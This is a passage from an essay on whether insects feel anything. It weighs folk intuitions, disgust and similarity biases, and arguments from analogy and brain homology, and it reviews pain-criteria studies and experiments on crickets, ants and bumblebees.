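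Sytsma replied in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that the result for Timmy shows a problem with the question. Timmy is an ordinary student who can obviously see and detect a colour, yet only 57% of participants said that he saw green and only 50% that he detected it. Sytsma pointed out that "saw green" sounds odd next to "located the green box". Participants may also have taken "detected" and "saw" to mean the same and ticked only "detected", which came first.

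He ran the study again in four versions. With nearly the original wording, 42% said Jimmy saw the colour. The share rose to just over half when he changed the phrase to "saw the blue box", and rose further when he moved "saw" to the top of the list. When he removed "detected", a clear majority said Jimmy saw the box. Björnsson and Shepherd consider these results ambiguous because the figures stay fairly close to 50%.

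Sytsma's criticism of the design is convincing, but neither his own results nor Weisman and colleagues' ratings of a robot's sight show that people think the robot has visual experience. In *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, Datteri (2025) calls for research into whether people believe the mental states they attribute to robots are real.

The denials of pain are easier to interpret, and they have been consistent. People denied that Jimmy felt pain even when the description gave him a face with changing expressions. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) similarly found that people explaining a robot's behaviour often mentioned perception, desire and thinking, but hardly ever feeling. The people judging Jimmy were told nothing about how he worked beyond a list of his camera, wheels and arms, so they seem to have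 relied on a general belief about robots. People who call a mosquito a little machine may be doing much the same, since few of them could say how a mosquito works.

### Whether a mechanism rules out feeling

Adleberg concludes that we should not rely on intuitions about systems described to us in mechanical terms, because the description affects whether we think a system is conscious, not whether it is. She is right about the style of a description, since a wasp cannot gain or lose feelings depending on how an entomologist writes about it. But a description also contains facts, and some of them may be relevant. If we learn that a "wasp" is a toy with a spring inside, we should change our minds about whether it has feelings.

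Knowing that a creature works by some mechanism is not enough to show that it feels nothing. In the *Monadology* (1714), the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked his readers to imagine a perceiving machine so large that they could walk around in it as if in a mill. They would find parts pushing against one another, but nothing that explained a perception. A visitor to an enlarged human brain would likewise find only cells exchanging chemicals and electrical signals, even if the brain's owner were in agony. If seeing only machinery were a good reason to deny feeling, the visitor would have to deny it to every human being.

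Leibniz thought that perception must belong to a simple substance and not to a machine. This does not support the intuition that insects have no experience. If human feeling depends on something besides the machinery, finding machinery in a wasp does not show that the wasp lacks that further thing. If human feeling depends on the machinery alone, then some machinery does feel, and we have to ask which kinds do.

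Every animal's behaviour has a mechanism, whether or not the animal feels. Finding a mechanism is equally probable in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the finding is not evidence for or against feeling.

A defender of the intuition could argue that perhaps only very complicated systems feel, and that we can understand a thermostat completely but a human brain hardly at all. This is a better argument, but it needs a theory of how much complexity feeling requires, and of what kind. How well we understand a system is also a poor measure of its complexity, because it depends on how long scientists have studied it. People would still feel even if neuroscientists came to understand the human brain completely.

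Knowing a mechanism is most useful when it reveals what causes a particular behaviour. We take a person's cry as a sign of pain because pain commonly makes people cry out. The enemy in the shooting game cries out because a programmer set a recording to play whenever a bullet hits him. Once we know this, the cry gives us no reason to think he is in pain, since the recording would play whether or not he felt anything. Players who ignore the cry are responding to a relevant fact, not just to a cold description of the mechanism.

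However, losing a reason to believe in pain does not give us a reason to deny it. After the discovery about the recording, we are left with the grounds we had before we heard the cry. We had almost no other grounds for suspecting that the game character felt pain. There may be other grounds for suspecting that an insect does, and explaining one of its responses does not remove them.

Hofstadter compares a mosquito's flight to the knee-jerk reflex. If a simple circuit makes the mosquito flee, its flight is weak evidence of fear. But when a doctor taps a patient's knee, the patient feels the tap even though feeling plays no part in the kick. Someone who studied only the circuit behind the kick would learn why the leg moved, but not whether the patient felt anything.

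## Similarity to humans as bias and as evidence

Most people who deny that a mosquito feels anything couldn't explain how its nervous system makes it flee, but they can see that it looks and lives nothing like a person. If they deny it experience because of this difference, their denial is evidence only if animals unlike us really are less likely to have experiences. Likeness to humans may be as irrelevant as the blob's speed, or it may be the best evidence we have, because humans are the only animals that can tell us what they feel.

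### How far people's reactions follow likeness

For *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) surveyed 3,500 people online about their reactions to photographs of organisms. Each participant judged 22 pairs of pictures drawn at random from a pool of 52 species, according to Bekoff (2020) in *Why Do We Feel Compassion and Empathy For Specific Animals?* Some answered a question about empathy and others a question about compassion.

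Miralles and colleagues then compared each species' score with its divergence time, which is how long ago its ancestors separated from ours. The longer ago they separated, the less empathy people felt, and the correlation was strong. Beyond a certain divergence time, empathy stayed at a minimum. Compassion followed much the same pattern, although people chose less spontaneously when asked about it.

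Faunalytics' *Love Thy Phylogenetic Neighbor?*, a summary of the study, notes that empathy declined gradually. It did not drop steeply between vertebrates and invertebrates, which animal welfare laws often treat very differently, or at any other boundary. A few species, including the oak, the beluga whale and the earthworm, did not fit the trend.

Participants in the study chose between two pictures, so a low score means only that people usually preferred the other organism. They were not asked whether the organisms have experiences, and someone who is sure that both a fox and a spider feel pain could still choose the fox every time. People also can't see divergence time in a photograph, so they presumably respond to traits that tend to go with it, such as a face or fur. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, suggests that our brains recognise faces, eyes,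 voices and movements like ours as signs of emotion, and that pets and children's stories strengthen the effect by regularly exposing us to mammals.

Other researchers have asked people directly about animals' minds. Urquiza Haas and Kotrschal (2015) cite several studies in which people attributed more human mental states to animals that looked and behaved more like humans. In one, *Attribution of Cognitive States to Animals* (1993), Eddy, Gallup and Povinelli asked people to rate animals' similarity to humans and their mental abilities. They concluded that the mental abilities people attribute to animals depend on physical likeness and also on familiarity, especially the attachment people form to cats and dogs. Dogs are no more closely related to us than cows are, so if people attribute more of a mind to dogs, kinship cannot be the reason.

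People may also have a motive for seeing less of a mind in a cow. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues found that people attributed fewer mental capacities to animals they considered suitable to eat. This could be because people avoid eating animals they think have rich minds, but in a second experiment, meat eaters attributed less of a mind to a farm animal when they read that it was going to slaughter rather than to another paddock. In a third, people who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards were more willing to deny that food animals have minds. An animal's mental capacities do not depend on whether someone plans to eat it, so a denial caused by such plans is not evidence about the animal.

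Most people in Western countries do not eat insects, but they do swat and spray them, and it is more comfortable to kill something that feels nothing. Hofstadter took his readers' willingness to swat a mosquito as a sign of what they believed about it. The results of Bastian and colleagues suggest that how people treat animals can also influence what they believe about them. Their experiments concerned animals eaten for meat, however, so applying this to insects is a guess.

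### Disgust and the empathy gap

Mikhalevich and Powell (2020) argue in *Minds without spines* that several biases help explain why ethics and policy leave out most arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans. One is an empathy gap. People empathise less with those who look unlike them or whom they find unattractive, and they tend to attribute fewer mental states to those they don't empathise with. Cuteness has the opposite effect, but few people find arthropods cute. Arthropods also tend to move faster than humans, which would further reduce the mental states people attribute to them if Morewedge and colleagues are right about speed.

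Mikhalevich and Powell think that disgust may matter more than any of this. Disgust probably evolved to keep people away from sources of disease. Some arthropods are parasites, and the larvae of some insects live in dung or rotting flesh. Only a small fraction of arthropod species threaten humans, but people seem to extend the reaction to the rest. Disgust can then lead people to attribute less thought and less pain to an animal.

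Much of the evidence for these effects comes from research on how people judge other people. Mikhalevich and Powell say we "might expect" disgust to have a similar effect on how people judge animals that provoke it directly, which is plausible but still needs testing. If they are right, people should attribute less pain to a cockroach than to a ladybird, even though both are insects with brains built on the same general plan. The conservationists' rating of the honeybee above the tree frog and the salmon is consistent with this, since bees have a much better reputation than most insects, though the conservationists may also have read about research on bees.

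Muehlhauser, by contrast, guesses that most people attribute consciousness to animals far too quickly, and that correcting for this should make us think consciousness is rarer. Both sides could be right if people overestimate the minds of dogs and underestimate those of cockroaches. Becoming more sceptical or more generous about animals in general would not then correct the intuition about insects.

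More than thirty commentators responded to Mikhalevich and Powell. Jonathan Balcombe recommended training people to watch animals closely so that they learn to see the minds of unfamiliar creatures, and John Marzluff wanted scientists to work with poets and artists. In their reply, *Affective sentience and moral protection*, Powell and Mikhalevich (2020) agree with both and add that emotion and intuition can help people find minds as well as overlook them.

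Ragusa likewise reports that people often feel more compassion for octopuses, bees and fish after learning about their intelligence, cooperation or parental care. But this does not show that the new reaction is more accurate than the old one, since a skilful film could make viewers feel compassion for a cardboard triangle. If people change their minds because they have learned a relevant fact about bees, their compassion adds no evidence beyond that fact.

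Other commentators, including Carrie Figdor and Jennifer Vonk, thought that Mikhalevich and Powell were themselves too human-centred because they base moral standing on sentience or other psychological traits. Powell and Mikhalevich reply that it is reasonable to start from what matters in humans and then ask where else it occurs, provided that the same standards apply to every animal. Any search for experience also has to start from humans, because they are the only animals we can be sure have it, but it is difficult to work out what the human case can tell us about insects.

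### The limits of imagination

One way to judge whether an insect has experience is to imagine being one, but our failure to imagine being a mosquito does not show that it feels nothing. Nagel's hypothetical Martians could not imagine being human, yet humans have experience. People also treat such failures inconsistently. They cannot imagine what it is like to perceive by sonar, yet they readily believe that it is like something for a bat.

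The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives the opposite warning. He thinks a mental state is felt only if the creature can have thoughts about that state, and that few animals, if any, apart from humans and perhaps the great apes can do this. On his view, a cat sees, wants things and has pain in a functional sense, but there is nothing it is like to be the cat. He knows that most people find this incredible, and in *Sympathy and subjectivity* he explains their reaction by the way they attribute mental states.

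People often try to work out what a cat perceives by imagining the world from its position. But they imagine every perception as felt. Carruthers writes that "we have no idea how to imagine a non-conscious perception". So once people accept that the cat perceives things, they will imagine it having experiences, even if it has none.

Anyone who tries to imagine being a thermostat will probably imagine feeling too cold and then switching on the heating. The feeling of cold comes from the person imagining it, so it doesn't show whether the thermostat feels anything. If we would succeed in imagining a creature's experience whether or not it had any, our success has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that it should not change how likely we think it is that the creature has experiences.

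Carruthers's point removes one reason for thinking that cats have experience, but it doesn't show that they lack it. His own denial that they have it depends on his theory that felt states require thoughts about those states, which many philosophers reject. He argues in the same essay that sympathy for animals can still be appropriate, because a frustrated desire can deserve sympathy without being felt. Someone who rejects his theory of felt states can still accept his point about imagination, that we may be able to imagine being a cat but not a wasp because cats are less strange to us.

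### The argument from analogy

A better case for the intuition relies on resemblance rather than imagination. Each of us knows directly that we ourselves have experiences, and we believe that other people do too because they resemble us. Muehlhauser gives the example of his mother, who talks about consciousness and reacts to things as he does, and whose brain is almost identical to his in form, function and evolutionary history. The resemblance is weaker for a chimpanzee, weaker still for a pig, and weakest for a fish.

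The argument is that if two things share many relevant features and one of them has a further property, the other probably has it too. A mosquito shares relatively few features with a human, so the argument gives us less reason to believe that it feels anything. On this view, people whose confidence declines from apes to insects may be responding sensibly to the evidence. The pattern that Miralles and colleagues found in people's empathy is roughly what we would expect from either a careful reasoner or a biased one.

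In *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs* (2016), the philosopher Michael Tye adopts Isaac Newton's rule that we should assign the same causes to the same kinds of effect as far as possible. If I pull back my hand and nurse it because it hurts, and an animal with an injured limb does the same, I should assume that the animal is in pain unless I have evidence of a different cause. The rule rightly gives us no reason to assume that the enemy in the shooting game is in pain, because we know that a recording causes his cry.

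Tye's rule gives less support to the intuition about insects, because it compares behaviour and an animal with a very different body can still satisfy it. If an insect protected a wound as we do, the rule would favour attributing pain to it unless someone could show that the behaviour had another cause. Tye uses this kind of reasoning to argue that bees and crabs have experiences.

Muehlhauser relies on a broader range of likenesses. When he asked himself what was influencing his own estimates of which animals are conscious, he identified four factors:

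- **Evolutionary distance from humans and similarity to the human brain.** We know little about consciousness except that humans have it and that brains produce it, so animals closer to us in these two respects are more likely to have it.
- **Sophisticated behaviour.** In humans, consciousness seems to accompany abilities such as long-term planning, and more theories of consciousness would count an animal as conscious if it had such abilities.
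- **Processing power.** A brain with more neurons probably performs a greater variety of computations, some of which may be conscious.

The table gives his ratings and the probability of consciousness he assigned to each animal. Several of the neuron counts are rough guesses.

| Animal | Millions of years since last common ancestor with humans | Brain similarity | Sophistication | Neurons | Probability of consciousness |
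|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 6.7 | High | High | 28 billion | 85% |
| Cow | 96.5 | Moderate to high | Low | 10 billion | 75% |
| Chicken | 311.9 | Low to moderate | Low | 221 million | 70% |
| Rainbow trout | 453.3 | Low | Low | 12 million | 60% |
| Fruit fly | 796.6 | Very low | Very low | 120,000 | 10% |
| Gazami crab | 796.6 | Very low | Very low | 100,000 | 7% |

These figures support a weaker claim than the intuition does. Someone who thinks it obvious that a fly feels nothing would presumably put the probability that it feels something well below one in ten. Muehlhauser's figure for the fly rises to 25% for consciousness of a kind he would care about morally, which he suspects is a slightly broader category.

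The table does not independently support his estimates either. He first consulted his intuitions, then asked what factors seemed to be affecting them, and afterwards adjusted the figures somewhat, rather than calculating the probabilities from the factors. He calls each factor very weak evidence, and the four are not separate pieces of evidence because they tend to go together. For example, closely related animals usually have similar brains because they inherited them from the same ancestor.

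Muehlhauser gave AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, a probability below 5% of being conscious. This was partly because AlphaGo has no evolutionary connection with humans and its "neurons" resemble ours only very abstractly. More importantly, he could largely trace what the program was doing, and he saw nothing in it that looked to him like consciousness. That judgement relies on an idea of which processes produce consciousness, not just on how unlike us the program is.

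### Which likenesses count

Arguments from analogy are easy to get wrong. Muehlhauser borrows an example of a bad one from the philosopher Gary Varner: cattle probably hatch from eggs, because turkeys do, and both are warm-blooded, have limited stereoscopic vision and are eaten by humans. Adding more similarities, such as hearts, lungs and bones, would not improve the argument. We know it fails because we understand how birds and mammals reproduce, and none of these similarities is relevant to that.

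Varner calls this kind of background knowledge a "guiding theory". Muehlhauser doubts that we have one for consciousness. Without one, we cannot be sure whether a mosquito's lack of a human-like brain bears on whether it is conscious. It may be relevant, as a cow's lack of feathers is to whether the cow hatched from an egg, or irrelevant, as the colour of the cow's coat is.

Evolutionary distance from humans seems to matter mainly as a rough guide to other features, such as what kind of brain an animal has. Starfish are more closely related to us than octopuses or bees are, because starfish and vertebrates belong to one major branch of the animal kingdom and octopuses and insects belong to another. But a starfish has no brain, and hardly anyone would take its ancestry as a reason to think it more likely than an octopus to have experiences. If we can examine an animal's brain, we should rely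 on its ancestry less.

Similar behaviour can also mislead. Muehlhauser quotes the neurologist Antonio Damasio's account of a patient who had an absence seizure, a brief epileptic disturbance of consciousness, during a conversation. The man stopped speaking and stared past Damasio. He then picked up a cup of coffee, drank from it, touched a vase and walked towards the door, without responding to his name. If he was not conscious of any of this, then even a human can drink coffee without experiencing it, and an animal that does something comparable may not be experiencing it either. Muehlhauser allows that the man might have had experiences he could not notice or report.

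The argument also assumes that we know what causes our own behaviour. *Toward a Science of Other Minds* (Povinelli, Bering and Giambrone, 2000) identifies as a founding assumption of animal psychology the idea that introspection reliably shows which mental states cause which behaviour. Introspection can be wrong even in simple cases. A person who touches a hot pan may say that they pulled their hand away because it hurt, although a reflex moved the hand before they felt anything. Someone applying Tye's rule would then base a poorly supported belief about an animal on a false belief about a human.

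Human cases have a great advantage because people can report what they do and do not experience. By comparing the two, researchers may learn which brain processes matter for experience, and could then look for those processes in other animals. Muehlhauser regards such reports as the best source of evidence about consciousness, but he does not think researchers have yet used them to identify any feature that strongly indicates it.

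The dispute about insects is sharpest over brain structure. Structures in two species are *homologous* if they descend from the same structure in a common ancestor. In *convergent evolution*, separate lineages evolve similar solutions independently, as birds and insects did with wings. Two of the commentators, Brian Key and Deborah Brown, argue that the evidence for consciousness is stronger in vertebrates than in invertebrates. Many vertebrates have brain structures homologous to ours, which gives us good reason to think that they are conscious, but insect brains largely lack such structures.

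Powell and Mikhalevich reply that insects may have evolved other structures that do the same job. They cite the biologist Vladimir Dinets, who pointed out that by Key's kind of reasoning, crickets would be deaf because they lack ears like ours, and fish would be unable to move because they lack legs. Scientists also long doubted that birds, which lack the six-layered cortex of mammals, were capable of complex thought. Baracchi and Baciadonna (2020), in *Insect sentience and the rise of a new inclusive ethics*, cite this as a warning against judging a species by its appearance.

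Mikhalevich and Powell also ask whether an argument from homology should cover only primates, all mammals, or every vertebrate. To choose, we would have to know which structures produce experience in humans. They add that biologists rely partly on function to identify homologous structures, and conclude that homology is no better evidence than convergence.

This last step goes too far, because homology gives us some reason to be more confident that a trout has experience than that a bee does. Suppose we do not know which feature of the human brain produces experience. An animal that inherited its brain from the same ancestor as we did is likely to share many features with us that nobody has thought to check, and one of them may be the feature that matters. An animal whose brain evolved separately may share only the functions that researchers have found so far.

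But a reason to be less confident that bees feel need not be a strong reason to deny it. Suppose that one in five animals with experience has a brain built like ours, and that only one in a hundred animals without experience does. Finding such a brain would multiply the odds that an animal has experience by 20. Finding that it lacks one would be much weaker evidence. Four in five animals with experience would lack such a brain, and so would 99 in 100 of those without, so its absence would multiply the odds that the animal has no experience by only about 1.24 (0.99 divided by 0.8). If only brains like ours could produce experience, its absence would prove that the animal has none. But people who believe in insect experience deny that only such brains can produce it, so their opponents can't just assume it.

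Chris Sherwin raised a different objection in *Can Invertebrates Suffer?* (2001). When a vertebrate responds as a human would, researchers often infer that it is suffering. Sherwin describes comparable responses in invertebrates such as cockroaches, flies and slugs, but people seldom conclude that these animals suffer. He thinks we should either be more cautious about arguing from analogy or take seriously the possibility that invertebrates suffer too.

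Mikhalevich and Powell also ask for consistency, and want the same evidence to count equally in vertebrates and invertebrates. Some commentators pointed out that one could also be consistent by becoming less sure that vertebrates feel. Powell and Mikhalevich reply that the evidence for feeling in vertebrates goes well beyond the kinds of behaviour also found in invertebrates. This answers the objection, but they thereby concede that we have more reason to believe that vertebrates feel than that invertebrates do. Consistency then requires us to count similar behaviour in a bee as some evidence of feeling, but it doesn't require us to be as confident about the bee as about a rat.

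### Cats, insects and artificial systems

A defender of the intuition might rely on common sense instead of argument. The philosopher Tom McClelland argues in *Agnosticism about Artificial Consciousness* that we cannot tell whether an AI system is conscious. He believes that his cat is conscious, and says that this belief owes more to common sense than to science or philosophy. But he does not think that common sense can be trusted about artificial systems, because it developed over a long evolutionary history in which there were none.

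If McClelland is right, we should distrust common-sense judgments about simple programs, both that they have experience and that they lack it. People can still have good reasons to think that the enemy in the shooting game feels nothing, but those reasons have to come from what they know about the program rather than from whether it seems conscious to them.

Insects are a harder case because, unlike programs, they were around throughout our evolution. But long exposure alone does not make our intuitions accurate. It also matters whether mistakes had consequences. Someone who misjudged whether a large animal was frightened or about to attack could have been killed, while someone who wrongly believed that mosquitoes feel nothing would have lost very little as long as they avoided bites. If Mikhalevich and Powell are right about disgust, our reactions to insects evolved partly to protect us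 from disease, and they could do that without tracking whether insects feel.

Even our intuitions about cats would have evolved mainly because they helped people predict behaviour. Someone who expects a frightened cat to scratch will be right whether or not the cat feels its fear. We therefore need other evidence that cats have experiences, and we have some, because cats are mammals with brains much like ours. Insects' brains are unlike ours, but that is weaker evidence that they lack experience unless we know that experience requires a brain like ours.

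The common-sense view of insects is also unclear. Almost everyone agrees about cats, but the surveys found no such agreement about flies or bees.

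## What is known about insects

Hofstadter's claim that a mosquito knows nothing is easier to test than his claim that it feels nothing, because beliefs and desires guide behavior. Roughly, an animal has a belief-like state if it stores information about the world and can use it in different ways depending on what it wants. It has a desire-like state if it keeps pursuing something and changes its approach when it meets an obstacle.

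### Beliefs and desires that need not be felt

Honeybees that find food fly home and perform a "waggle dance", from which other bees learn the food's distance and direction. Those bees can then fly to a place they have never visited. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Turner, an American pioneer of research on animal minds, argued that trial and error could not explain how wasps find their way back to their nests.

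Chittka and colleagues describe experiments in which bees seem to know what they are looking for. Honeybees could not learn to tell two camouflaged shapes apart, even after long training. After practising with the camouflage removed, they could distinguish the camouflaged shapes accurately. In another experiment, bumblebees foraged among artificial flowers, a few of which held a plastic crab spider. When a bee landed on one of these, sponge-covered pincers briefly trapped her. Afterwards the bees hesitated at every flower and rejected many safe ones, as if they expected a spider.

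Bumblebees can also apply what they learn through one sense to another. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020) discusses a study in which bees learned to associate sugar with scent arranged in a particular shape, such as a cross or a circle. They then preferred visual patterns of the same shape.

Similar evidence suggests that insects have desires. Chittka and colleagues report that bumblebees repeatedly went out of their way to reach an area with small coloured balls, which they rolled even though they got no sugar for it. Bees give up on an empty flower after a few visits, but these bees rolled the balls more over time. Young bees rolled them more than old ones did, just as young vertebrates play more than older ones. The bees' persistence is good evidence that they wanted to roll the balls, but it doesn't settle whether they enjoyed it.

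Some of these findings have simpler explanations. Honeybees in one experiment received sugar for correct choices and bitter quinine for mistakes, and could leave without choosing. They left more often when the task was hard, which could mean that they knew they were unsure, or only that they had learned to associate certain displays with quinine.

Even so, it is hard to maintain that insects have no mental states at all. If only creatures with language had real beliefs, cats and babies would have none either. Hofstadter's argument about mosquitoes relied on the idea that an insect gains too little from categories to justify the weight of the extra neurons. Bees also have to fly, and they evidently do benefit from categories, though we can't assume that mosquitoes have every ability that bees have.

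None of this shows that insects have experience. In *Sympathy and subjectivity*, Carruthers held that cats perceive and want things without feeling anything, and one could say the same of bees. Birch notes that Carruthers has since changed his view. According to the global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. Carruthers now argues that if this theory is the whole truth about human consciousness, there is no fact of the matter about whether other animals are conscious.

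### From the vertebrate midbrain to the insect brain

The best-known argument that insects do have experience comes from a biologist and a philosopher, Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*. It has four steps:

1. In vertebrates, connected structures in the midbrain, an evolutionarily ancient region beneath the cortex, build a model of the animal's own body as it moves through space.
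2. An animal that represents the world from its own point of view in this way has experience.
3. Structures in the insect brain do the same job.
4. Insects therefore have the capacity for experience.

The most relevant midbrain structure is the superior colliculus, which helps an animal turn towards objects. Barron and Klein compare it with the insect's central complex. Both combine information from several senses, represent the moving animal in its surroundings and send signals to the systems that control movement. This representation helps the animal find its way and distinguish changes caused by its own movement from changes in the world. Barron and Klein conclude that experience goes back to the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago.

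They do not claim that the central complex and the midbrain have a common origin, so they avoid the argument from homology that Key and Brown use against insect experience. Their conclusion depends on whether a model of this kind is enough for experience, and the evidence for that comes from humans.

Barron and Klein take the idea from the neuroscientist Björn Merker, who relied on evidence from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cortex is missing from birth. Carers reported that the children turned towards things, seemed to recognise people and reacted with apparent emotion to their siblings. Birch explains that critics were not persuaded because the children have varying amounts of cortex left, which might account for their behaviour, and because they cannot tell anyone what they experience.

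A second line of evidence comes from adults waking from anaesthesia, whose midbrains were active when they first opened their eyes on command. Parts of the cortex were also active, however, and people can sometimes respond to simple commands while unconscious, so opening their eyes does not prove they were experiencing anything.

The most serious objection comes from *blindsight*. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet do better than chance when researchers make them guess about an object there. Their midbrain is intact, so if we believe their reports, a working midbrain is not enough for visual experience, at least in humans.

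The biologist Jon Mallatt considers Klein and Barron's reliance on Merker's disputed ideas a weakness, though his commentary mostly supports them. A critic can also accept everything they report about insect brains and still doubt that insects have experience. A bee could hardly navigate without tracking her own position, but it does not follow that tracking it feels like anything. If Merker is right about humans, the argument shows that insects have experience, but the human evidence does not settle whether he is right.

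### Eight criteria for pain

Other researchers have looked for signs of pain without first choosing a theory of experience. In 2020 the UK government asked Birch to lead a study of which animals are sentient, and his team drew up eight criteria. The team's findings on octopuses, crabs and their relatives led Parliament to include these animals in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. *Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) applied the same criteria to six orders of insects.

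| Criterion | What researchers look for |
|---|---|
| Nociception | Receptors that detect harmful stimuli |
| Sensory integration | Brain regions that combine information from different sources |
| Integrated nociception | Nerve pathways from the receptors to those regions |
| Analgesia | Painkillers change how the animal responds to harm |
| Motivational trade-offs | The animal weighs harm against reward |
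| Flexible self-protection | The animal tends, guards or rubs the injured place |
| Associative learning | The animal learns to avoid what has harmed it |
| Analgesia preference | The injured animal seeks out painkillers |

Flies and cockroaches met six of the criteria, and bees, wasps and ants met four, according to ScienceAlert's *Crickets Respond to Injuries in a Way That Suggests They Feel Pain*. Mosquitoes, which Hofstadter ranked close to a thermostat, belong to the same order as flies, Diptera, so they are in one of the two groups that met the most criteria.

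No single criterion proves that an animal feels pain. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023) write in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* that the review covered more than 300 studies, and that pain becomes more likely with each criterion an animal meets. The scores do not measure how much pain an animal feels.

A low score can also mean that nobody has done the experiments. Crickets met another criterion when one team tested whether they tend a burn, and ScienceAlert reports that they now meet five. Flies scored six and bees four, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that flies are more likely to feel pain.

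Gibbons and colleagues assessed whole orders of insects, so research on fruit flies counts towards the score for mosquitoes. Much of what is known about how insects respond to injury comes from a single species of fruit fly. Until recently, it was the only insect in which anyone had studied lasting oversensitivity after an injury, according to *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* (Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes, 2026). Mosquitoes are related to fruit flies and probably share much of their nervous system's design, but tests on fruit flies are weaker evidence about mosquitoes than direct tests would be.

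### Injured crickets, flies and ants

The cricket experiment tested for flexible self-protection. Researchers in Sydney touched one antenna of each of 80 house crickets with a probe heated to 65°C, hot enough to activate receptors that detect harm but not to cause lasting injury. Each cricket also had a trial with an unheated probe and one with no contact, in random order. The team filmed the crickets for ten minutes after each trial, and the people scoring the films did not know which treatment a cricket had received.

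In Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*, the researchers write that after the hot probe, the crickets were more than twice as likely to groom the affected antenna and spent about four times as long doing so. They concentrated their grooming on the heated side, which counts against the idea that the probe had only agitated them. The grooming tapered off over several minutes, as a person rubs a burned hand until the sting fades. The study's preprint, *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, reports that males and females responded alike, in more and less stressful surroundings.

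Grooming that lasts for minutes is harder to dismiss as a reflex than a flinch, but damaged receptors might keep firing for minutes and keep prompting the cricket to groom. Changes that last for days are harder to explain this way. Fruit flies that had lost a leg later began trying to escape from a 38°C surface, which had not bothered them before, and they were still oversensitive 21 days after the injury. Vorjans and colleagues explain that the injury killed nerve cells that normally suppress the escape response. Those cells were in the ventral nerve cord, roughly the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, but the brain also had some part in the escape, because flies without heads could not complete it.

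Vorjans and colleagues looked for the same effect in black garden ants. They cut off the end of one leg in some ants, burned it in others, and only anaesthetised and handled the rest. They then put the ants on a plate that slowly heated up, and recorded the temperature at which each group's movement clearly increased. There were between 70 and 100 ants per treatment. These are the results after 96 hours:

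| Measure | Uninjured | Amputated | Burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed rose at | 38°C | 36°C | 40°C |
| Time spent moving rose at | 40°C | 38°C | 38°C |

The amputated ants reacted at a lower temperature than the uninjured ones on both measures, as expected if the injury had made them oversensitive. The burned ants did so on only one measure. The difference also varied over time. After 20 minutes, both injured groups began to spend more time moving at 36°C, while the uninjured ants began to at 38°C, though the anaesthetic had not fully worn off by then. After 24 hours, the amputated and uninjured ants reacted at the same temperature on both measures. There was weaker evidence that the injured ants responded more strongly to temperatures harmful even to uninjured ants, and it did not last.

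The burned ants also limped. Twenty minutes after the treatment, 43% of them were limping, compared with 3% of the uninjured ants.

Vorjans and colleagues had thought that ants might be unlikely to show such responses, since workers readily sacrifice themselves for the colony. They conclude that their results are consistent with "pain-like processing" in insects but do not claim to have shown pain. *Honeybee Sentience*, a review written to inform EU welfare policy, describes bees that groom their wounds at length but classifies this as a protective reflex, not as conclusive evidence that they feel anything.

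### Optimism and liking

Other experiments have looked for good moods in bumblebees. In one, bees learned that a blue target held sugar water and a green one did not. Some then received an unexpected, tiny drop of sugar solution before they saw a target of an in-between colour. These bees flew to it sooner than the others, as a person in a good mood might be more optimistic about something uncertain. The effect depended on dopamine, a chemical also involved in reward in mammals.

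The sugar might have made the bees more active. *Shared feelings?* describes a later experiment that ruled this out by giving bees a choice between two arms of a T-shaped maze instead of timing them, since being more active would not make them prefer one arm. Each group had 48 bees. When the maze was blue, for example, the right arm held a 50% sugar solution and the left arm held water. When it was green, the left arm held a 30% solution and the right arm held water. The bees then entered a maze of an in-between colour, and those that had received a surprise drop of sugar were more likely to choose the arm that had held the stronger solution.

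A 2026 study separated how much a bee wants food from how much she seems to like it. Bumblebees keep extending and retracting their tongue-like mouthparts after finishing a drop of sugar water, according to one of the researchers in Macquarie University's *Bees 'facial expressions' may be a sign of their inner lives*. When they taste salty water, they back away, shake their heads and wipe their mouthparts. The team filmed these reactions in bees from 18 colonies, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Bumblebees seem to lick their lips after sweet treats*.

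Researchers put several chemicals on bumblebees' bodies. Dopamine and octopamine made the bees more eager to feed but didn't change how they reacted to the taste, while anandamide strengthened the "liking" reaction. Asian Scientist's *Bumblebees Make 'Yum' And 'Eww' Faces, Study Finds* (2026) notes that wanting and liking also depend on different chemicals in mammals.

A chemical that increased bees' drive to feed did not increase their reaction to sugar. This is more informative than another demonstration that bees seek out sugar, because it suggests that they evaluate the taste separately from their drive to feed. But evaluating something as good need not feel good, and the researchers did not claim to have proved that bees feel pleasure.

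### Natural zombies

Sceptics can accept the results of all these experiments. Shelley Adamo, Brian Key, Christopher Hill and Sean Allen-Hermanson are among those who have argued against insect experience, and Birch summarises a common form of their argument. Engineers could build a robot that did all the impressive things insects do, and we would not conclude from this that the robot had experience. Insects may likewise be "natural zombies", which act intelligently while feeling nothing.

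People with blindsight pick up information about an object and use it to guess correctly, yet say they have no experience of it. So at least some perception in a living brain can guide behaviour without being felt. Allen-Hermanson suggests that all of a bee's perception may be like this.

Much simpler systems also show some of the behaviour that researchers treat as a sign of pain. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a one-millimetre worm with 302 neurons, can learn to avoid a harmful stimulus, and so can a rat's spinal cord after researchers have disconnected it from the brain. Animals that have repeatedly suffered shocks they could not escape often stop trying to escape even when they can, which looks like despair. Chittka and colleagues point out that researchers have produced the same state in headless cockroaches.

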